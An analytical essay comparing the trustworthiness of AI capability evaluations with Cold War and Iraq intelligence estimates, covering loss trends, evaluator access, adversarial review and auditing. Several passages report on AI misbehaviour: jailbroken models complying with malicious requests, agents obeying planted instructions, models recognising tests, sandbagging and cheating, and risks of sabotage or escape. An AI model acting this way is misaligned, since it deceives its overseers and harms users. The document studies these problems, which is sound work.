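In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that companies usually keep secret, the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text. The loss is

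loss = −average of ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Lower is better. OpenAI measured 13 models on some of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the typical probability given to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

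Few people dispute that the loss fell, but it is less clear what the fall means. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits the code sample was small, and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens along the way, which can change the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

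The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So progress before 2026 was faster than the loss suggests, which makes a sevenfold speed-up in AI as a whole unlikely.

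The cause of the acceleration is disputed. If AI is now improving the methods for training AI, the acceleration may be self-reinforcing. But OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. An OpenAI executive had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. If gw is right, the steep part of the line should flatten when the backlog runs out, whereas it should stay steep or get steeper if AI is driving the improvement. Results from a few more models would help settle which explanation is right.

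METR examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions.

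LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the points fit a one-time jump followed by a moderate acceleration quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, nostalgebraist, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the method later. METR may have had good evidence against this explanation, but outsiders can't tell.

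Anthropic has since released a little more. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on it to publish its loss data, and four days later Kaplan (2026) did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind" to OpenAI. Milgrom's model of disclosure predicts roughly this, since when one company discloses, rivals that stay silent look worse.

For now, the data support the claim that OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026. Whether AI caused the speed-up remains open.

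### When the tester also has a stake

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download them. CAISI found them worse than the leading American models at most tasks and much less secure. When evaluators used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

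The US government had a stake in these findings. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 promoted American AI abroad and called for evaluations of Chinese models, including whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When CAISI's results came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used them to warn against relying on foreign AI. The software developer Eric Hartford called the report a political attack disguised as science. He objected that CAISI had found no spyware or back doors but had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a threat to national security.

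Other testers can help settle this, because they can download the same weights and run the same kinds of attack. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, and the University of Pennsylvania had already tried 50 harmful requests on an earlier DeepSeek model, which blocked none of them. That supports CAISI's finding that the safeguards were weak. But the same method succeeded 96% of the time against a model from Meta, an American company that also releases its weights. The weakness therefore wasn't limited to Chinese models, which supports part of Hartford's complaint.

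CAISI's measurements may be accurate even if the comparison is selective. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, so its tests could not show what DeepSeek does with its app users' data, which is a separate worry. A government can also have mixed interests in an evaluation. A finding that Chinese models are insecure discourages people from buying them, but a finding that they are behind weakens the argument that the United States must urgently build more compute to keep its lead.

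### Why a model is harder to count than a missile

Analysts could count a Soviet launch pad once they had a clear photograph of it, but an AI model's ability depends on the task, its tools, its instructions, and how much money the tester spends on running it. A failed test may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Failing to find Soviet missiles was also inconclusive at first, but satellites eventually covered most of the places where missiles could be, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a model might be able to do.

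Tests are therefore better at exposing understated claims of danger than exaggerated ones. When Mythos took over a simulated network, the result disproved any claim that AI couldn't do that. If it had failed all ten attempts, Anthropic could still have said that it would have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools, and might have been right. It is fair, then, to ask a company that claims a model can do something dangerous to show a trusted evaluator at least one success.

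Behaviour is also harder to test than ability. A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but it is harder to show whether the model would do so unasked when millions of people are using it. The missile analysts had a similar problem, since they could not learn Khrushchev's intentions from photographs of launch pads. AI testers have an added difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it is being observed.

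AI models may recognize when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. Models have become far more capable since then. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is, and if it deliberately does badly, they will make it look less capable.

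Evaluators can partly check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not doing so (*Progress Report*, 2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. This method works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI expects that simulated networks without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Replacing the tests is expensive. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, and a new model may be able to do most of the tasks by the time that work is finished.

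If companies agree to slow down when a measurement passes a threshold, they will have a reason to make their models score badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a company that builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, and it looks incapable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but to catch a subtler one they would need to examine the company's training methods and data.

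### Testing on the company's terms

An AI company can decide whether outsiders see an unreleased model at all, whereas the Soviet Union could not stop satellites from photographing it. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had access for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR estimates that measuring a model's time horizon normally takes at least one to two weeks, so ten business days leaves little time to investigate unexpected results. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. OpenAI may have answered honestly, but METR was taking the company's word for part of what it was checking.

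Taking no money from AI companies helps, but evaluators still depend on them for access to models. A company may withhold its next model from an evaluator that embarrasses it, even if it never threatens to. Funding a test can also give a company access to its contents. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and their solutions. The public learned this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems.

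Better terms would start with a right of access, by law or long-term contract, that a company couldn't withdraw after a bad result. Access should last for months and cover training records and versions of the model without safeguards. The evaluator should announce its tests beforehand, publish all the results and control the final text. A company would still need to protect real secrets, but an independent party should confirm that each redaction protects one. METR's right to say what kind of evidence is missing is a useful minimum.

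Money for outside evaluators could come from a fee that all large developers pay into a common fund for several years at a time. No single company could then cut off an evaluator, and evaluators' budgets wouldn't depend on finding danger. Governments could pay instead, but the DeepSeek evaluation shows that governments have their own interests. It would be safer to fund at least two evaluators from different sources and give them all access to the same models.

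## When does review by opponents correct an estimate?

Two evaluators with the same access can still make the same mistake if they think alike. Adversarial review tries to avoid this by letting people inclined to disagree with an estimate examine it and its evidence. The best-documented attempt was in 1976, when the CIA opened its secret data on Soviet nuclear forces to three groups of outside experts. All three were officially "B Teams", but "Team B" usually means the group that studied what the Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for.

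### Why the CIA let its critics in

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, scientists, retired officers and former officials who reviewed the agencies' work. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller and senior figures from Motorola, Polaroid and the defence contractor TRW. The board thought the estimates were too low, as forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s had been. A letter in the CIA's files shows that the board had already told President Nixon in April 1974 that it disagreed with a national estimate.

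On August 8, 1975, the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter proposing a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would make their own estimate from the same data. Henry Kissinger had warned Ford that morning that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", though he agreed that the estimates could be better, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

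William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted the plan, and the heads of the other intelligence agencies unanimously backed him. He asked the board to examine the next estimate before deciding. He also had current and recently retired CIA staff review the agency's record on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. *Team B* (Pipes, 1986) quotes Lionel Olmer, the board's executive secretary, calling their review "so condemnatory" that it left no room for argument. Olmer was hardly neutral, since his board wanted an outside review, but the criticism he described came from the CIA's own people.

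The board found weaknesses in the next estimate too, and asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby. On May 26 an aide asked Bush's permission to send the board a draft of the ground rules, and Bush wrote on the note, "let her fly!! OK". The Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* says he caved in to pressure. Ford was facing a challenge from right-wing Republicans, and Donald Rumsfeld's Pentagon wanted to weaken support for détente, Kissinger's policy of easing tension with Moscow. Pipes thinks Bush was brave to let outsiders criticise his agency, and he may have been, even if he was also under pressure.

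### Twelve weeks with the secret data

One team studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another whether Soviet air defences could stop low-flying American bombers, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. All three could use the data that the CIA's own analysts, known as Team A, were using for that year's estimate. Some of it was so sensitive that the outsiders had to read it at CIA headquarters.

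The CIA easily found experts for the technical teams. For the team on objectives, it approached two other people before Bush chose Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who had criticised détente. Pipes took two members from the CIA's list and added seven of his own, including Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The CIA approved these nine and rejected two others. The introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the members as people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

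Pipes had asked CIA officials whether his team should act as judges or advocates, and they told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). They had at most twelve weeks, and admitted in their report that this was too short.

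The team's members did argue among themselves. In September, Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and that deterrence was a fringe benefit. General John Vogt thought that the Soviets would rather avoid war, and that they wanted forces so strong that America would hesitate to use its own. But nobody had joined the team to argue that the existing estimates already exaggerated the danger.

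Team A and Team B exchanged drafts in late October and met on November 5 in a crowded room at CIA headquarters. The CIA sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to debate generals, ambassadors and professors. Pipes remembers one analyst starting to criticise Team B's draft, being asked a question, and sitting with his mouth open, unable to answer. His account is better evidence of the difference in rank between the teams than of what Soviet leaders wanted.

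The heads of the two teams presented their findings to the board on December 2, and Bush signed the new estimate on December 21. The Boston Globe had already described the secret exercise in October. The New York Times put it on the front page on December 26, a few weeks before Jimmy Carter took office promising arms control and a smaller defence budget. Pipes had given the Times reporter an interview after a senior CIA official encouraged him to, but he said he never found out who first leaked the story.

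Keeping Team B's report secret did not protect either side. At their meeting on December 2, the team's members learned that the CIA had refused to declassify it, and Paul Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit it. Politicians and columnists then argued about the report for years, though hardly any of them had read it.

People also disagreed about whether the exercise had changed anything. The Times reported that Team B had reversed the estimate, and Pipes said the CIA had drastically revised its draft. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the estimate, replied that the agencies had grown more worried each year because of new evidence and had accepted only some of the outsiders' points. Garthoff, writing after most of the records were public, found that Team B had little direct effect. It made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged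 the military services' intelligence chiefs who already agreed with it.

### What the Senate found

Much of what outsiders know about the exercise comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee thought outside experts could legitimately review the estimates, and regretted that the agencies hadn't used more such experts before. It found that the technical teams and the CIA's analysts had listened to each other, and that these teams "clearly made a constructive contribution".

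The committee was much more critical of the objectives team. It found that the two sides had exchanged few views on the broader questions, and that the team had spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the advisory board and the CIA's director had agreed that it would produce alternatives to the new one. Pipes said that the CIA officials he spoke to had left the scope of the work to the team. Above all, the committee objected that the team's members represented only one segment of opinion, so "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It also criticised the CIA for sending junior staff to the debate, and both sides for paying too little attention to anything except weapons.

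The committee did not try to decide whose estimates were right, so what it called "constructive" may not have been correct. At a joint meeting in September, Roland Herbst of the missile team said his group believed that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the estimate allowed, but that there was no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. Garthoff later found that Pipes's team had overestimated the accuracy of those two missiles. The missile team may have made the same mistake, since it also leaned toward higher accuracy.

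The review of missile accuracy had the advantage of a question with a factual answer, because better intelligence can reveal roughly how far a missile lands from its target. The Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, who thought outsiders might usefully evaluate weapons but that an independent analysis of objectives was obviously impractical. His second claim seems too strong. A government that wants military superiority has to buy the weapons, so a theory about its aims can be used to predict its purchases. Team B made several such predictions.

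### 500 bombers again

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire, a medium bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | The programme would continue apace | The Soviets deployed none |
| SS-20, a shorter-range missile | The Soviets might convert it to reach America | They converted none |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was unlikely to restrain it | Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

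Garthoff, who made these comparisons, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate were wrong, and that Team B's specific corrections always made the threat look bigger. He was not neutral either, since he had helped negotiate the arms treaties that Team B distrusted. But the number of Backfire bombers doesn't depend on his opinion, and it was less than half of what Team B forecast.

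Team B's reasoning about submarines is more worrying than its forecast about bombers. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways of finding American submarines without sound, but nobody had seen them deploy such a system. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. But the lack of a visible system had to be at least some evidence of safety, because seeing one would have been evidence of danger. The Air Force had reasoned in much the same way as Team B in 1961, about missiles that nobody had found.

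Team B made a better point in the same passage. The agencies had said the Soviets had little chance of success in the next ten years, though they admitted knowing little about the research. Team B objected that the chance was not zero, and it could have limited its criticism to that.

Team B was also partly right about the CIA's methods. It accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Garthoff also gives examples of this, such as analysts who expected a huge fleet of tanker aircraft because America would have wanted one. Stoertz acknowledged that later estimates paid more attention to Soviet military doctrine and that the B Teams deserved some of the credit. But Team B's own picture of Soviet thinking led to worse predictions.

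### Is it unfair to complain about hawks?

Pipes replied to his critics that a claim is true or false regardless of the motives of the person making it. Nobody accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of wishing the patient harm. He complained that journalists and politicians asked why Team B reached its conclusion but never whether it was right.

He also had grounds to complain about the Senate inquiry. By his account, a recently retired CIA officer drafted the report, relied mainly on the CIA for information, and invited nobody from Team B to testify. The committee eventually let three Team B members read the draft, and removed some accusations after they objected. This is a reason for caution about the committee's judgements, but Team B had already admitted the main charge, that its members all leaned the same way.

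Two senators on the committee saw nothing wrong with that. Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that the purpose of the exercise was to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with those estimates. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 would have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop argued that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

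Moynihan's example counts against his argument. By 1962 the agencies had already abandoned the missile gap and were about to start underestimating Soviet missiles. A panel of people who had doubted the gap would probably have pushed the estimates further down. Similarly, Team B came in to correct the low estimates of the 1960s when, according to Garthoff, the agencies were already beginning to overstate the threat. One participant in the September meeting, whose name the CIA has blacked out, said that periods of overestimation and underestimation tended to follow each other. Critics chosen because of one mistake may therefore worsen the opposite mistake that follows it.

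Wallop was right that accuracy matters most, and Moynihan also proposed judging estimates by how well they predicted events. Team B did badly by that standard. But nobody in 1978 could check a forecast of the number of bombers in 1984. Readers who have to act on an estimate before its predictions can be checked can only judge how it was produced, so the committee's complaints about procedure were worth making.

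Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. The records show that the board wanted a bleaker estimate, but not that its members thought it would be false, and most of them probably believed what they said.

### How to choose an opponent

A panel picked for its gloomy views is like the interested source in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, whose warning barely changed the odds. A finding that the CIA was about right would have been stronger evidence, because with the same error rates the panel would have been four times as likely to reach it if the threat was modest as if it was grave. Readers can therefore learn more from the panel's arguments and predictions than from its expected conclusion.

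The review would have been better with opponents on both sides. Garthoff thinks the CIA needed a more imaginative "Team C", which might have considered that the Soviet Union was getting weaker. Hart pointed out that the estimates already had internal critics, since the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. But most of those critics also thought the estimates were too mild, and Wallop complained that for years their views had appeared only in "little footnotes". Outsiders who thought the threat was smaller would have added a view that both teams lacked.

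The two sides also have to answer each other, preferably in writing, so that the outcome doesn't depend on who is quicker in debate. The CIA had planned for Team A to comment on Team B's report, and for a panel of senior readers to evaluate the whole experiment. Garthoff judged that the process ended without fully confronting the opposing views. Team B's recommendations would have made such a confrontation harder in future. It wanted a new adversary team every second year, with a report that would go straight to the president and that other agencies could criticise only afterwards.

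Team B also made the excellent recommendation that each major estimate include a review of the previous two to ten years of forecasts on the subject, written by analysts who had not made those forecasts. If Team B had followed the same rule, its forecast of 500 Backfires would have been reviewed every year, and readers would have seen it failing long before 1984.

### Twenty-two people argue about extinction

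The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, has tried something similar with AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

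At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse almost as bad) by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group still thought a catastrophe was more than 100 times as likely as the sceptics did.

The participants searched for questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

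This seems surprisingly little, but it follows partly from how probabilities work. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% gives METR an even chance of finding the ability. If she would move to 25% after a positive finding, she must move to 15% after a negative one. Suppose also that a sceptic at 0.12% gives a positive finding a 10% chance and would move to 1% if it happened. She must then fall to about 0.02% if METR doesn't find the ability. A positive finding would make both forecasters more worried, but it would widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 24. A negative finding would narrow it to about 15.

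The study met several of the conditions that Team B didn't. It included opponents from both sides, required them to engage with each other, and recorded their predictions as numbers. But nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon, and most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. The groups were closer on the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time. Much of their argument was therefore about how quickly AI would become dangerous, which matters a great deal for deciding what to do now.

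The institute chose participants with strongly opposed views, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general. It found many of the worried participants through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the institute's work and also funded research on AI safety. That could have biased the study towards alarm, but including equal numbers of sceptics limited the effect, and the sceptics were not persuaded to share the alarm.

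In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due from an earlier and larger tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants. The superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated AI progress. Participants who had been more accurate so far did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-run danger. Outsiders therefore can't yet use the record to decide which group to believe about extinction, and they have reason to be suspicious of anyone on either side who claims that recent events have settled the matter.

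### Reviewing a company's risk report

AI companies have begun to ask outsiders to review their written arguments about risk as well as test their models. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or escape its control. METR reviewed the report and published its own opinion. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disputed some of the reasoning and evidence.

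Donors fund METR, but Anthropic chose it as the reviewer and decided what it could see. METR was otherwise a good choice because its staff tend to take the dangers of AI seriously, so they had good reason to look for flaws in an argument that the risk was low. Their agreement was therefore more informative than agreement from someone who had never worried about AI.

The same reviewer is less suitable when a company says that something alarming is happening. In October 2026, METR assessed the claim that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which people worried about AI already tended to believe. METR had the data but was not much inclined to doubt the claim, while the forum users who suspected a one-time jump lacked the data. In 1976 the CIA solved the second part of this problem by giving its critics the files.

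An AI company that wants outsiders to believe a warning could do the same. People outside the company could choose two reviewers, one who thinks the danger is exaggerated and one who thinks it is understated, and the company could give both the evidence. Each reviewer would write down what they expect to see within a year if they are right, and reply to the other in public. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, but most of the predictions could be published. If the sceptic became more worried after seeing all the evidence, that would persuade outsiders far more than another warning from the company.

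Review by opponents would not work equally well for every claim. Reviewers could check within months whether a model finds more software flaws than the last one. A claim that China would use a lead in AI to dominate other countries is closer to the question Team B faced. To test that claim, reviewers would first have to agree on what China would do in the next year or two if it had such a plan.

### The auditors due by New Year's Eve

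Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised more regular outside review. On September 29, 2026, they signed an accord with President Trump, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates at first, but on December 3 the companies agreed with the White House's AI task force that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

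Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to find the client's models safe, or at least to describe problems gently. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but the law sets accounting standards and punishes auditors who ignore them. AI auditors will start with fewer established standards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so they will have chosen their auditors before settling some of the standards that the auditors might apply. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, which could fix this.

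Auditors may be useful even if they are not opponents. They can check whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, whether its safety team can delay a release, and whether anyone switched off the monitoring. They are much less likely to settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or whether a company needs another data centre to prevent one.

The audits are also better suited to catching understated threats than exaggerated ones. An auditor hired to monitor safety will look for dangers that the company has missed or played down. If a company tries to win a government contract by exaggerating what its next model could do, the auditor's basic task doesn't require it to object. The task force could ask auditors to check public warnings against the company's own test results and report mismatches in either direction.

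Who reads the audits also matters. Colby chose CIA staff to review the agency's record, and by Olmer's account they were harsh anyway. Their study helped force a change because people outside the CIA knew what was in it. If an AI auditor shares its findings only with the company that hired it, the company can easily ignore even a harsh audit.

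## What does secrecy hide, and what does declassification recover?

A company can keep a harsh audit secret and publish a mild summary. In October 2002 the American government published a summary of its intelligence on Iraq that was more alarming than the secret version. The agencies gave Congress a secret National Intelligence Estimate that contained many doubts, and days later published a white paper that left most of them out. Congress voted that month to let President George W. Bush use force. After the invasion in March 2003, American searchers found no biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991.

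### What the white paper left out

The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in 2004. These passages come from the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*:

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" |
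| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" and two other agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably had 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" agents | The same claim without "We judge that", and with "potentially against the U.S. homeland" added |

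Readers of the white paper could not tell how little information the agencies had, though the figures hardly changed. "A few hundred" tons is within the range in the secret version, and the white paper's list of the chemical agents Iraq was making was worded slightly more cautiously, since it began with "probably".

Officials told the committee's staff that "we" no longer fitted because the white paper was to represent the whole government, and that they had cut such phrases "purely for stylistic reasons". This is possible. Removing hedges from an alarming text always makes it more alarming, so the consistent effect of these cuts doesn't show what the editors intended.

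Style doesn't explain the other changes. In the secret estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq was developing drones "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", and the Air Force's intelligence director disagreed in a footnote. The white paper left out the footnote, although the Air Force knew more about drones than any other agency. It also added words about a threat to the American homeland. According to a committee aide, neither the CIA's director, George Tenet, nor the official who oversaw the estimate could say who had put them in.

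The white paper was also not really a summary of the estimate, because the agencies had begun writing it in May 2002, at the request of the White House's National Security Council, and Congress didn't ask for an estimate until September. Officials rushed the estimate out in weeks, though such work commonly takes months, and merged parts of it into the draft white paper.

### Rockets or centrifuges?

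The most important disagreement was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most of the agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. They called the attempted purchases "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Energy Department disagreed, and both thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, still accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The State Department's analysts did not, and in a passage Kaufmann quotes, they declined to give "a timeline for the completion of activities it does not now see happening".

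The evidence favoured rockets. A presidential commission's *Case Study* (2005) explains that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Kaufmann adds that the tubes' coating suited rockets but not centrifuges, and that Iraq had ordered 120,000 of them, far too many for enriching uranium.

The other agencies had asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. They should have asked how much more likely Iraq was to order them if it wanted centrifuges than if it wanted rockets. Suppose a country building rockets would order exactly these tubes 90% of the time, and a country building centrifuges only 5% of the time. Someone who first thought the two purposes equally likely should then put the chance of centrifuges at about 5%.

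When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". The commission concluded that the analysts' theory "almost could not be disproved", because they took both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it.

The white paper mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own experts on enriching uranium. A reader who saw "most" on one side and "some" on the other would naturally have sided with the majority.

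### What the inquiries found, and where they stopped

In July 2004, the Senate committee published a report of more than 500 pages. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the committee found that the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had the weapons, and faulted the CIA for sometimes paying too little attention to other agencies' dissents.

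The presidential commission thought it had been reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. In 1991 the agencies also discovered that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear bomb than they had estimated, and they did not want to be fooled again. But the suspicion "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

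Nearly all the US intelligence agencies' information about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings made this kind of mistake worse, because repeated reports from one source looked like confirmation. Some people inside the agencies seriously doubted Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell.

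Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, though three Democratic senators on the committee disagreed. They wrote that officials had pressured analysts by making public claims before the estimate existed and by repeatedly asking them to revise their judgements.

Jessica Mathews, whose think tank had already published its own study of the failure, complained in the Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004) that the committee had told "less than half the story". She noted that the agencies' judgements had changed sharply during 2002, always towards a greater threat, and thought pressure was the only good explanation. The commission gave another, that frightened analysts read thin evidence in light of what they already believed. Both could be true. The commission relied partly on analysts' assurances that nobody had made them change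 a judgement, but an analyst who had given in to pressure would have been reluctant to admit it, and might not have noticed.

Mathews had a stronger case about what the inquiries had left out. The committee had put off examining how officials used the intelligence, and published its findings on their public statements only in June 2008. The commission had no authority to study the question. Yet some of the worst exaggeration happened when officials presented the intelligence to the public. UN inspectors had said that missing growth medium "could have produced about three times as much" anthrax as Iraq had admitted making. President Bush said the inspectors had concluded that Iraq had "likely produced two to four times that amount", and called it a massive stockpile capable of killing millions.

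Kaufmann goes too far the other way when he writes that the errors "did not result from mistakes by U.S. intelligence agencies". He wrote before either inquiry had reported, and both found a great many mistakes. The agencies overestimated the threat, and officials then exaggerated that estimate.

### Would publishing the doubts have stopped the war?

Much of the contrary evidence was public before the invasion of Iraq. Two weeks beforehand, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American support for an invasion still rose, from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003.

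Kaufmann gives five reasons why public debate failed. The administration changed the subject of the argument, controlled the release of intelligence, and had a president's authority behind it. The press, independent experts and the opposition failed to challenge it effectively, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis.

He uses a theory of voting to explain how the subject changed. Suppose 60 of 100 voters think the United States can stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours without a war, and the other 40 want to remove Saddam Hussein. Officials persuade 25 of the 60 that the important question is whether he will attack America. There are now 65 votes for war, although nobody has changed their mind about Iraq's neighbours.

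Control of intelligence helped the administration make its case. It publicised the alarming parts of the estimate and kept secret the caveats and dissents, of which Kaufmann counts forty. But some contrary intelligence did reach the public. On October 9, 2002, the Washington Post reported the agencies' view that Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked.

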